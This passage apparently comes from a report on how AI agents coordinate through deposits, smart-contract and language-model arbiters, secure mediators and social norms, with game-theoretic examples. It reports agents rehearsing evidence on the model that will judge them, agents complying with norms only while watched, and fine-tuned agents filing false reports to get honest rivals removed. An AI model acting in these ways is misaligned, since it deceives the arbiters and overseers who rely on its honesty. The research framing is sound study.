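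Arbiters also sometimes find against an agent that obeyed. If this happens with probability $e$, disobeying raises the expected loss by only $(p-e)D$, so the deposit has to be above $1/(p-e)$. With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, that is about 1.43. If the contract destroys forfeited deposits, an agent that obeys loses $0.1 \cdot 1.43 \approx 0.14$ on average and expects 1.86 instead of 2. Signing is better than mutual defection only if $e/(p-e)$ is below 1, so the arbiter has to be more than twice as likely to find against an agent that disobeyed as against one that obeyed. The contract could avoid this waste by paying forfeited deposits to the other agent, but each agent would then profit from false accusations.

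In the slot game, the agent that loses the ruling already does best to yield if it expects the winner to insist. The deposit matters if the loser hopes to make the winner yield instead, which would raise the loser's payoff from 1 to 3. If the gate system catches a breach with probability $p$, a deposit above $2/p$ removes this incentive, so the deposit of 3 is enough when $p$ is more than two thirds.

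### Results that the code fixes

The arbiter can be ordinary code that applies a rule such as "the truck with the longest delay gets the slot". Once the log is submitted, the result is fixed, and anyone can check it by running the code. *The Agent Economy* gives the example of an agent that pays another to perform a computation. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and a smart contract verifies the proof and releases the payment.

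Nobody can bribe or persuade a smart contract. But it can't deal well with a case its programmers didn't foresee, such as a truck that was late because its driver stopped to help at an accident. Also, once an agent obtains the log the contract relies on, that agent can work out the result.

A human jury or a language model can handle unforeseen cases. Nobody can compute its ruling in advance from the contract's code, although the agents may be able to estimate it. This helps preserve the uncertainty about the outcome that makes both agents willing to defer, but it also makes a wrong ruling harder to prove.

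### Jurors who vote in secret

Kleros is a dispute resolution service on the blockchain Ethereum. Lesaege, George and Ast (2020), in *Kleros Long Paper*, illustrate it with a French entrepreneur who hires a programmer in Guatemala and is unhappy with the website. Their contract holds the payment and lists the possible rulings: refund the client, give the programmer another week, or pay the programmer. If they can't agree, a jury decides:

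1. People who want to be jurors stake tokens, and the system draws some of them at random. The chance of selection is proportional to the stake, so nobody gains by opening many accounts.
2. Each juror reads the evidence, chooses a ruling and publishes a hash of the vote combined with a secret random number. This commits the juror to the vote without showing it to anyone.
3. When voting closes, the jurors reveal their votes and numbers, and the contract checks them against the hashes.
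4. The ruling with the most votes wins, unless someone appeals. Jurors who voted for another ruling lose a deposit, which the rest share along with the fees.

A juror earns money by voting as the other jurors do, without seeing their votes. The two parties defer to the jurors' ruling, while the jurors coordinate by predicting one another's votes. Lesaege and colleagues expect the jurors to settle on the honest ruling because it is the Schelling point, the choice each juror expects the others to make.

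The deposit must also be large enough to discourage jurors from guessing. Suppose three jurors are each paid a fee of 2, and reading the evidence takes effort worth 1. A juror who reads it picks the winning answer 90% of the time, and one who guesses picks it 50% of the time. By the paper's formulas, a careful juror earns about 1 on average. If the deposit is 1, a guesser earns about 0.67 when the others are careful, so guessing is still profitable. If the deposit is 3, a guesser loses about 0.22 per case.

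Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* objects that the Schelling point may differ from the just verdict, for example because jurors settle on the simplest answer. In a reply, which the Laboratory also published, Kleros argues that jurors, unlike people picking arbitrary numbers, have evidence and rules that usually make some rulings look fairer than others. This is plausible when the evidence points clearly one way. But if a careful reader would reach an unusual conclusion, a juror who expects the others to read carelessly does better by voting with them.

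### Language models as arbiters

GenLayer, a blockchain project, replaces the jurors with language models. According to GenLayer's *FAQ*, one computer, the leader, runs the contract and proposes a result, which other computers check independently and vote on. Since models may word the same judgement differently, a contract can have them compare the results against stated criteria instead of requiring an exact match. Anyone can appeal within a set period, and a larger group then reconsiders the case.

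*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced models with access to public information closely matched human rulings on disputes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. When bettors disagree about what happened, holders of a token called UMA vote on the final ruling.

But different models may favor different sides. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by three members of Kleros, describes a test on 99 real disputes between the cryptocurrency exchange Lemon and its customers. The models had the same instructions as Kleros's human jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human result. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases but sided with Lemon in 10 of the other 11, so customers won 5.

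In one of these ten cases, a customer disputed a charge of about \$60 on a card that had been dormant for years. Opus 4.7 found strong signs of fraud. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defense was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. Neither position is absurd, so if a contract doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof, the outcome of such cases depends on which model is chosen.

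### Mediators that forget

Agents may be reluctant to show an arbiter their private information. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mediator that runs in a *trusted execution environment*, part of a computer chip that hides a program's data even from the machine's owner. The hardware can also issue an *attestation*, a proof of which program it is running.

Their example is an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay before seeing the idea, but could steal it after seeing it. Suppose the idea is worth 1 with the investor's help and 0.4 without. If nothing prevents theft, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 0.4. With the secure hardware:

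1. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into it, and the investor's agent has a spending limit.
2. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the agents bargain.
3. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. An equal split of the 0.6 gain leaves the inventor with 0.7 and the investor with 0.3.
4. If they don't agree, the hardware deletes everything, and the investor learns only that there was no deal.

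The delivery companies could use the same method to find out whether B would give up the slot for a price A is willing to pay, without revealing what the slot is worth to either. But if failed attempts carry no penalty, A can start with a very low offer and raise it a little each time until B's agent accepts. The companies therefore have to limit the number of attempts.

Secure hardware isn't perfectly secure. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that $k$ of them would have to collude to steal it. If each has an independent probability $p$ of getting caught, and all pay a penalty $C$ when anyone is, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth at most

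$$\frac{k\,\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)}{(1-p)^k}\, C.$$

With $p = 1/2$, this limit is $C$ for a single provider and $21C$ for three.

Agents may also fail to trust the hardware when they should. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention. Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the ten, scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told in the prompt that the environment was not secure and 0.45 when they were told it was secure. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

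The failed attestation made all ten models more guarded, but the successful one had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more, going from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed much less. The environment wasn't secure and the attestations were simulated, so the cautious models weren't wrong about their situation, though they couldn't have known this from the prompt. A company could work around the problem by verifying the attestation with ordinary software before sending its agent in, then instructing the agent to disclose.

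### What was available by late 2026

Kleros has been running on Ethereum since at least 2020, and Lemon uses it for some customer claims. Services designed for AI agents are newer. GenLayer says none of the main standards for agent payments includes a way to resolve disputes.

Internet Court is one attempt to fill this gap. In March 2026, Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) listed a version for agents that ran on a test network. The parties write a statement, guidelines for judging it and a definition of acceptable evidence. If both later agree on the outcome, the contract settles at once. Otherwise, an AI jury on GenLayer rules for one party or returns "undetermined". Cartagena (2026) reported in *Internet Court aims to become the legal infrastructure for agentic commerce* that in July, 27 companies announced the launch of Internet Court as an open standard.

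Other projects were still plans. In October 2026, the head of the payments company Circle described a system in which AI and human arbitrators would decide whether to release payment for an agent's disputed work. He did not describe it as live, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. IETF's *ADRP* (April 2026) is a draft dispute protocol for agents that builds on tamper-evident logs of agents' actions. The draft had no official standing and was due to expire on October 27.

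It is also unclear whether courts would enforce these rulings. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that Kleros considers its process arbitration in the legal sense, but in 2020 Lesaege and colleagues described the legal status of its decisions as a subject of research. If courts don't treat the rulings as arbitral awards, a party that wins more than the contract holds may be unable to collect the rest.

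### Getting facts into the contract

A smart contract depends on someone to report what happened at the loading dock. If the gate operator falsely reports that A insisted, the contract takes A's deposit just as it would if the report were true.

The agents can require matching reports from several sources, such as the gate, a camera and the trucks' location data. They can also ask a jury, but the jurors have to rely on the same sources. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes conflicting evidence about the physical world as an unsolved problem for AI arbitrators, and recommends starting with purely digital disputes. It is much easier to establish whether an agent delivered a file that passes an agreed test than whether a load of fruit was about to spoil.

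### When circumstances change

Contracts that nobody can stop also bind agents in situations the agents never considered. Suppose the police send both trucks to the nine o'clock door because of a fire. A contract that checks only the gate log would take the deposit of the truck that was supposed to yield.

An easy remedy is to let the parties change the terms if both agree. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, explain why this is risky. In a case from around 1900, a company hired fishermen in San Francisco for \$50 each plus two cents per salmon, and took them to its cannery in Alaska. Once there, they refused to fish for less than \$100 plus the two cents, and the company agreed. The new terms might have reflected a real change, since the fishermen may have believed that the company's nets were inadequate. Or the fishermen might have been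 exploiting the fact that the company couldn't replace them. The trial court upheld the new terms, but the appeals court rejected them.

Holden and Malani argue that smart contracts can prevent this kind of pressure by imposing damages that nobody can renegotiate. If each fisherman had lost a \$60 deposit by stopping work, demanding an extra \$50 would have left him worse off. With an ordinary contract, the fishermen could have made the company waive the penalty as part of the new deal. But under the smart contract, they would also have lost their deposits if they had stopped because the nets really were useless.

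So the parties have to choose between terms that resist pressure and terms that adapt. An arbiter who can excuse a breach offers a compromise, because neither party can change the terms alone or force the other to agree to a change. This works only if the arbiter can tell a real emergency from a pretext, and two courts disagreed about that in the fishermen's case.

### Manipulating the arbiter

The operators of the computers that maintain the ledger can see messages before they become final. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how operators already exploit this in financial markets by inserting their own trades just before or after other people's. Agents might also flood a network so that a mediator never receives a rival's message. In the slot dispute, someone could delay A's evidence until after seven o'clock, or show it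 to B early. The contract can reduce these risks by allowing plenty of time and having both agents submit hashes of their evidence before either reveals it.

A party could also bribe the jurors. The slot is worth 2 more to the winner than to the loser, and A needs only two of three votes. The jurors' deposits alone don't prevent this, because two bribed jurors who vote for A are in the majority and lose nothing. They lose their deposits only if somebody appeals and the final ruling goes against A.

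In Kleros, each appeal goes to twice as many jurors as the previous round, plus one, so a jury of 3 is followed by juries of 7, 15 and 31. Bribery becomes more expensive each time, but so does the appeal. If each juror costs 0.1, the first appeal costs 0.7, the second 1.5 and the third 3.1. An honest loser who had to bear these fees wouldn't pay for the third appeal even if it was certain to win, because the slot is worth only 2.

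Lesaege and colleagues propose that outsiders fund appeals in return for a share of the other side's stake if the side they back wins. They also point out that a successful appeal pays an honest juror on a corrupt jury very well, because a juror who was alone in agreeing with the final ruling gets all the fees and lost deposits from the round in which they voted.

Appeals take time, but the truck has to use the dock door at nine. The companies could follow the first ruling at the dock and use later rulings only to transfer money between them. Forethought suggests a similar series of appeals for AI arbitration, in which a small fee buys a deeper automated review, a larger fee brings in human auditors, and a court is the last resort.

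### Rehearsing the ruling

An agent may be able to test its case in advance on the language model that will judge it, which it couldn't do with a human jury. It can then submit whichever version of its evidence works best, or propose as judge the model that tends to favor its side. On claims of \$60 each, the results for Lemon's disputes imply an average payout of about \$8.50 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and \$1.80 with ChatGPT 5.5. A company that has run both models can name the one that awards less in its standard terms.

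The three Kleros members suggest lists of approved models, disclosure of the version used, a right to object, and panels of several models. Panels average out the biases of individual models, but not a bias they all share. The parties can also have the contract draw the models at random from a long list after the evidence is submitted, which makes it less useful to rehearse arguments on a model beforehand.

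The agents could also agree on an arbiter before they have a dispute. The Polymarket study found that models couldn't tell from a market's rules whether it would end in a dispute, because disputes arise from later events. Similarly, two companies that choose an arbiter for a whole season can rehearse invented cases, but they don't yet know what the real ones will be.

Predictable rulings also have an advantage, because when both agents know how the arbiter will rule, the one that would lose can yield without paying for a hearing. Forethought proposes publishing past rulings so that parties can foresee outcomes before they commit. This is useful for disputes that arise under an existing agreement, but it also helps an agent choose a favorable arbiter. Publication is therefore safest when neither agent knows yet which side of future disputes it will be on.

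### Commitments that make things worse

Agents can also use smart contracts to make threats. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a smart contract as a cut in a *game tree*, a diagram of the possible moves. Deploying the contract removes some of its owner's future moves, which makes the owner a *Stackelberg leader*, a player that commits first while the other watches and responds. In their example, the leader commits to causing a disaster for both players unless the follower accepts an outcome with a payoff of 1 for the leader and −1 for the follower. Without the contract, the follower could ignore the threat because the leader would never carry it out.

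This power can destroy value. Suppose B can build a ramp at the dock for 1 and earn 3 from it. A could block the ramp with its trucks, which would cost A 0.5.

1. Without smart contracts, B builds the ramp and gains 2. If A demands 2.5 for not blocking it, B refuses, because A would only hurt itself by carrying out the threat.
2. With smart contracts, A can wait until the ramp is finished and then deposit 1. The contract destroys the deposit unless B pays A 2.5 or A blocks the ramp.
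3. If B refuses to pay, A loses 0.5 by blocking the ramp and 1 by leaving it alone, so it blocks the ramp.
4. B would rather pay and keep 0.5 of the ramp's earnings than lose all 3. But it has already spent 1 on building, so it ends up with −0.5.
5. B foresees this and doesn't build the ramp. Both get 0.

The ability to make the threat leaves B worse off by 2 and A no better off. In the model, A's contract removes the branch where A isn't paid and leaves the ramp unchanged.

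B might respond with its own contract that makes B unable to pay. But if A moves first, its contract can depend on B's, for example by blocking the ramp if B has done this. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach call this a *reverse Stackelberg* game. Moving first is never a disadvantage, because the first mover can always choose a contract that does nothing.

A game is *Stackelberg resilient* if adding smart contracts creates no new equilibrium. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) proves that even a simple market with an impatient buyer and two or more vendors isn't resilient. Agents can check small games before they play. If all moves are visible and only two players have contracts, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's algorithm finds the outcome in time roughly proportional to the number of positions times the number of endings. With unlimited contracts or hidden moves, the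 problem is intractable in general, so an agent may be unable to tell whether a game is resilient.

Before B builds the ramp, A could reassure B by depositing 3 in a contract that destroys the money if A ever makes such a threat. But the contract would have to recognize threats that A makes through another account. A protocol that lets agents revoke clashing commitments, such as Boomerang, gives B time to respond, but A could still keep its threat. B could also safely refuse to pay if A had backed its threat with a deposit of less than the 0.5 it costs to block the ramp.

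## Social norms as shared procedures

People settle many small disputes without a contract, a deposit or an arbiter. A driver who reaches a loading dock second usually waits, even if nobody there could force them to. Defenders of deference see laws, social norms and moral principles as familiar forms of what they propose, namely arbitration procedures that many people follow, each governing a narrow part of behavior. If so, norms show that deference can work among large numbers of people who barely know one another.

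### Conventions and social norms

The philosopher David Lewis defined a *convention* in 1969 as a regularity in behavior that each agent does better to follow if it expects everyone else to follow it (as summarized in *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast, 2011).

In the slot game, "the first truck at the gate insists and the second yields" can be a convention. Suppose B follows it and each truck is equally likely to arrive first. A then averages 2 if it also follows the convention, 1.5 if it always insists, and 1 if it always yields.

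A *social norm* involves more than self-interest. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, in which the members of a group act in a certain way and hold two kinds of beliefs about it. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs about what others typically do, and *normative expectations* are beliefs about what one ought to do.

"Warn other companies about road closures" would be a social norm in the prisoner's dilemma. A purely self-interested agent saves 1 by keeping quiet, so it complies only if it would lose more than that by breaking the norm, for example through criticism or lost business.

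Suppose criticism lowers an agent's payoff by 1.5 if it keeps quiet while the other passes on a warning. When B warns, A now gets 2 by warning and 1.5 by keeping quiet. When B keeps quiet, A still gets 0 by warning and 1 by keeping quiet. Mutual warning and mutual silence are both equilibria, so the norm has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Bicchieri considers this the characteristic effect of social norms.

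*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls behavior normative when a conventional pattern of approval or punishment encourages it. Driving on the correct side of the road, for example, is both conventional and normative, because it is in each driver's interest and others condemn anyone who doesn't do it.

### Norms as a choreographer

*Social norms as choreography* (Gintis, 2010) compares a norm to a choreographer who gives each player an instruction. Traffic lights, for example, show "go" to one line of cars and "stop" to the other. Each driver does best by obeying if the others do, so the instructions form a correlated equilibrium.

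Gintis explains property in the same way. Two agents want a territory worth $v$, and each can fight or back down. If both fight, an injury costs the loser $w$, which is more than $v$, so each expects $(v-w)/2$. If both back down, each expects $v/2$. When nothing distinguishes the agents, each fights with probability $v/w$ in equilibrium and expects

$$\frac{v}{2}\left(1 - \frac{v}{w}\right).$$

With $v = 4$ and $w = 5$, each agent fights 80% of the time and has an expected payoff of only 0.4. If a norm gives the territory to whoever found it first, and each agent is equally likely to be first, they never fight and each has an expected payoff of 2.

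This account has two demanding conditions. First, the agents need similar beliefs about how likely each situation is. Gintis allows for some known differences, but thinks the analysis fails if agents fundamentally disagree about how their society works.

Second, the choreographer has to know everything relevant that the players know. Otherwise, an agent may have a private reason to disobey. Gintis gives the example of police officers who earn a reward for reporting crimes but can take bribes to let suspects go. If the reward is 10 and the bribe is 12, a purely self-interested officer takes the bribe, but one who values honesty at more than 2 files the report. Gintis's term for this willingness to give up some gain to follow a norm is *normative predisposition*.

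The model assumes this predisposition, which Gintis attributes to human evolution. In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno (2016) argues that a pure theory of rational choice can't fully explain why norms motivate people. AI agents may not share the human predisposition, so their developers might have to instill it through training or instructions.

### Law as a common classification

Hadfield and Weingast argue that a society without police could enforce laws if ordinary people all classified conduct in the same way, because they could then punish wrongdoers together.

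Their model has one seller and two buyers. Suppose A and B each regularly buy a dock slot from a warehouse for 10. The slot is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the warehouse 6 to provide. The warehouse can occasionally take a buyer's money without providing the slot, which saves it 6. If only the victim then boycotts the warehouse for one period, the warehouse loses 4 in profit, so cheating still pays. If both buyers boycott it, the warehouse loses 8 and does better by being honest.

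The buyers decide separately whether to boycott, and it may be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, they might disagree about whether a truck that arrives twenty minutes late forfeits its slot. They need what Hadfield and Weingast call a *common logic*, a public system of reasoning that classifies each act as wrongful or not. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a court could provide it.

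B has a selfish reason to join the boycott even when A is the victim:

1. Suppose the warehouse has a chance to cheat each buyer in 20% of periods. If nothing deters it, a purchase is worth $0.8 \cdot 15 - 10 = 2$ to B on average.
2. If the threat of a joint boycott deters all cheating, a purchase is worth 5.
3. Joining a boycott for one period therefore costs B 2, but protects a gain of 3 in every later period.
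4. If B doesn't join, A concludes that the common logic no longer suits B. A stops boycotting too, and both lose their protection.

The common logic can differ from B's own view of what is wrongful. If only half of the acts B objects to are wrongful under it, each later purchase is still worth 3.5.

### Comparing norms with deference

All three accounts include a common rule, but they differ in the other features of deference.

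| | Cases nobody foresaw | Obedience before agents know the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| **Convention** | No answer, unless people extend the rule | Not needed, because following the rule pays |
| **Choreographer** | An answer only if it can issue a suitable instruction | Needed when it lacks the agents' private information |
| **Law as common classification** | An arbiter applies the general principles | Agents support the system before they know its future rulings |

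Simple conventions are the weakest example of deference. If the first truck breaks down at the gate, the rule about arrival times doesn't determine whether the second should wait. The agents also don't have to commit to the convention, since they can reconsider each morning and still find it best to follow it.

Law comes much closer to a shared decision procedure. Hadfield and Weingast expect a lasting common logic to contain general principles that an arbiter can apply to circumstances nobody has imagined. The buyers in their model support this logic without knowing how it will classify future disputes. They can withdraw if it stops serving them, but they judge it by its expected value over many cases, much as an agent does when deciding whether to accept an arbitration procedure.

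### Conventions among language models

Language models can establish conventions without a central authority. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five interactions, and the prompt didn't tell them that they belonged to a larger group.

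All four models settled on a single letter. Three did so by about round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. In further tests, groups of up to 200 agents also reached a consensus in about the same number of rounds. The agents did this without reading one another's code or knowing whom they would meet next. But the letters were all worth the same, so the agents had no conflict of interest like the one in the slot game.

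The process was also biased. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically consistent with no preference. By the third interaction, they picked M 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of Qs and Ms. This small bias grew as the agents kept interacting. So a group of agents may favor one convention even if each agent seems impartial when tested alone.

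### Learning a group's rules

An agent that joins an existing group has to find out which rules the group follows. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) put an agent based on GPT-4 in a simulated farming village, where one or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. In one experiment, the villagers all obeyed the same chieftain and criticized anyone who didn't.

Sarkar and colleagues gave some agents a module that estimated whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticize an action. It gave more weight to the chieftains whose judgments matched the villagers'. Agents with the module followed the right chieftain at least 90% of the time in every setup, while agents without it often failed to. In another experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain. With five villagers, agents with the module almost always ignored the chieftain too, while agents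 without it often kept obeying. The researchers ran each setup only three times, and the villagers followed fixed scripts.

Unwritten rules are harder. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 50 arbitrary norms for simulated places such as cafés and shops, including which door to use and what shape a queue should take. A newcomer spent 200 steps among other agents, and a red X marked anyone who had just broken the norm. The newcomer then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

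Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the tests in a familiar layout, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. Human participants reached 88%, although this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents mustn't move within six cells of a member of another group. It watched other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but revised this belief only after the community punished one of its own moves. Most human participants reported learning either from watching others or from both watching others and making their own mistakes.

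These results favor explicit procedures. An agent can follow a rule it knows without modeling the whole community, but inferring an unwritten rule requires interpreting many other agents' behavior. Training may help, but it had only a modest effect on the small model Li and colleagues tried. The model's success rate on unfamiliar norms rose from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned little from watching others.

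### Vague norms

Agents may interpret the same norm differently. If A thinks the warehouse broke the rules and B doesn't, A boycotts alone. A may also wrongly conclude from B's absence that B no longer supports the rules. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that joint punishment can last only if such ambiguity is limited.

Their remedy is a single arbiter with the final say, as in a legal system with one supreme court. The agents then don't have to reach the same interpretation independently, but they have to recognize the same arbiter.

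Informal norms have no such arbiter, but discussion can help. Muralidharan and colleagues had simulated communities of twelve agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, an agent could contribute up to 10 tokens to a pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group. The agents also privately reported what they thought was typical and what was acceptable.

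When the groups could talk before contributing, the standard deviation of the agents' views about typical contributions fell from 0.85 tokens in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. For acceptable contributions, it fell from 1.01 to 0.32. Without discussion, the agents' views also converged, but less closely. The agents therefore agreed more closely on what others did than on what they should do. The four models were small, and larger ones might behave differently.

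### Bad norms that last

A norm can be stable without being good for everyone. Suppose a third buyer, C, also uses the warehouse, but a boycott by A and B is enough to deter cheating. A and B can then maintain rules that protect only the two of them. Hadfield and Weingast describe the same possibility for two members of an elite and a peasant.

Agents can even punish good behavior. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which prompts made language-model agents very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished agents that tried to punish cheating.

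One reply is that agents whose help is necessary can demand fair treatment. If the warehouse will cheat unless C joins the boycott, the rules have to serve C as well. This doesn't protect agents whose help the others don't need.

Another reply is that groups can replace bad norms. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already settled on one letter and added agents that always used a different one. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the group started with. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without outside pressure. But a small committed minority could overturn a good convention just as easily.

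Cooperative norms may be more resilient once they are well established. Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four of the twelve agents with ones that considered half the usual contribution acceptable. When they did this after 20 rounds, the gap between the new agents' contributions and everyone else's almost vanished within five rounds, but some of it remained when they did it after 10.

### Who pays for enforcement

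Punishing others can use up an agent's own resources. *In Search of Machine Normativity* also describes a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another. When the agents could spend resources to punish others, those running Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while those running Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

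Hadfield and Weingast argue that each buyer punishes to preserve a system that benefits it. This works in their model because there are only two buyers, and a boycott fails if either doesn't join. With a thousand buyers, one absence would hardly matter, so each would be tempted to leave the boycott to the rest.

Agents can also use penalties that take less effort to impose, such as criticism. *MoltNet* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts about one protocol had flooded some communities. Of the 60 other communities that discussed the protocol, 30 complained about it. However, complaints deter only agents that care about them.

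Refusing to help a free-rider costs even less. In one of Gintis's models, each agent in turn can pay a cost $c$ to give a needy stranger a benefit $b$. The helper may later need help too. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it permanently by refusing to help someone in good standing. If $p$ is the chance in each period that a waiting agent will be the next to need help, the norm is stable when

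$$\delta > \frac{c}{c + p(b-c)},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight an agent gives to the next period compared with the present one. With $c = 1$, $b = 2$ and $p = 1/2$, the weight has to be above 2/3.

The norm depends on everyone knowing who is in good standing. If agents can see only a fixed number of past actions, they can't always tell a free-rider from someone who refused to help one. Gintis shows that, under this limit, a rule of always helping those who deserve it fails. Long histories are also hard to interpret, and the models in CoopEval cooperated less when they had more history.

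This fits a hypothesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* that cooperative norms emerge in small, close-knit groups whose members interact repeatedly. Ashery and colleagues' larger groups could establish a convention without close ties because nobody had to enforce it.

### Faked compliance

An agent may follow a norm only while others are watching. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that the same cooperative behavior can come from shared expectations, imitation or strategic calculation, so behavior alone doesn't reveal why an agent cooperates.

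An agent's reason for following a convention often doesn't matter, since a truck that yields only to avoid a clash still yields. The reason does matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent without a genuine commitment will keep quiet about a closure if it expects nobody to find out.

Agents can also pretend to enforce a norm while using it against their competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Agents could report rule-breakers, and at first the system removed any agent that was reported. The researchers had fine-tuned half the agents on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents often filed false reports, and the system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones.

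Ye and Steinhardt's best overall solution has a small language model check reports and gives each agent a reliability score. An agent with $v$ accurate reports and $f$ false ones has a score of

$$\frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)},$$

where $k$ sets how heavily false reports count. With $k = 3$, an agent that has filed two accurate reports has a score of 0.8. One false report lowers it to 0.5, and a second to about 0.29. The system checks an accused agent only when the scores of those who report it add up to at least 2/3, so an agent that lies repeatedly soon can't trigger a check alone.

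The researchers measured how well each system removed rule-breakers while sparing honest agents, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. The table shows the results with the fine-tuned agents.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports and track reliability | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The second system also ranked first or second among five designs in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of dishonest agent. But it relies on the language model that checks the reports, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test agents that try to deceive that model.

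## Coordination among many weakly linked agents

Most of the arrangements described so far work best when agents can talk, read one another's code or meet repeatedly. *Weakly linked* agents communicate little, know little about one another and have no long shared history. One example is a delivery agent that visits hundreds of docks and rarely meets the same competitor twice.

### What each agent has to know

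If $n$ agents coordinate by simulating each other, each needs a model of every other agent, for a total of $n(n-1)$ models. If they defer to one procedure instead, each agent has to read and understand only that procedure, for a total of $n$ readings. With 100 agents, simulation requires 9,900 models and deference requires 100 readings. Adding another agent requires 200 new models under simulation, but only one new reading under deference. The models are also harder to use, because simulations that start other simulations can multiply without limit.

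This count exaggerates the difference when each agent deals with only a few others. If each of the 100 agents meets five competitors, simulation takes 500 models. But an agent that meets 1,000 strangers once each has to build 1,000 models to simulate them, and it uses each model once. If it defers to the procedure instead, it can reuse its understanding of the procedure every time.

The count also leaves out work that only deference requires. The agents have to agree on a procedure, although each would gain from one that favors it. They have to run it on the same facts, so somebody must give them all the same log. They also need to know who follows the procedure. If each of 100 agents checks every other, they make 9,900 checks. A single monitor could make 100 and publish the results, but everyone would then have to trust the monitor. Still, checking whether a truck yielded when it was supposed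 to is usually easier than predicting everything its agent might do.

### When the agents are alike

Simulation again takes little computation if the agents are similar. If 100 companies use agents built on the same four language models, each agent has to understand four designs instead of 99 competitors. An agent can predict another that runs on the same model by working out what it would do itself in the other's position, though their owners' instructions and private information may still differ.

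*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how predictable such groups are and why predictability isn't enough for coordination. In one test, nine agents each had one job left and one round in which to run it. They chose simultaneously between two servers, one that could take six jobs and one that could take two. All nine ran on the same model, received the same prompt and couldn't communicate. An outdated report listed the larger server as down, but the prompt included a record of a request that had just succeeded there.

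With four of the five models, all or nearly all the agents chose the larger server, so about six jobs ran when eight could have. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average. The researchers could predict average results from how often a model chose each server. In conditions where the choices varied, the predictions were off by an average of 0.06 jobs.

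An agent that makes the same prediction can't easily benefit from it. If it expects the others to crowd onto the larger server, it does better to choose the smaller one, but every copy that reasons the same way will choose the smaller one too. Nine identical agents that choose independently do best if each picks the larger server with probability 0.74, which completes 7.4 jobs on average.

The agents need something that distinguishes them. When each of the nine agents received a different random number, with no explanation, groups running GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6. When all nine received the same number, they completed 5.12, because some groups sent most of their requests to the smaller server. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger server whatever numbers it saw.

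Haiku did respond to an explicit rule in the prompt, which told agents with a number below 0.22 to use the smaller server and the rest to use the larger one. Sol and Haiku both followed it exactly and completed about 7.5 jobs. But telling only the agents with low numbers what to do reduced GPT-6 Luna's completions from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the agents given no instruction also chose the smaller server. If the agents had numbered places on a list, a rule could send the first seven to the larger server and the last two to the smaller one, and all eight possible jobs would run every time.

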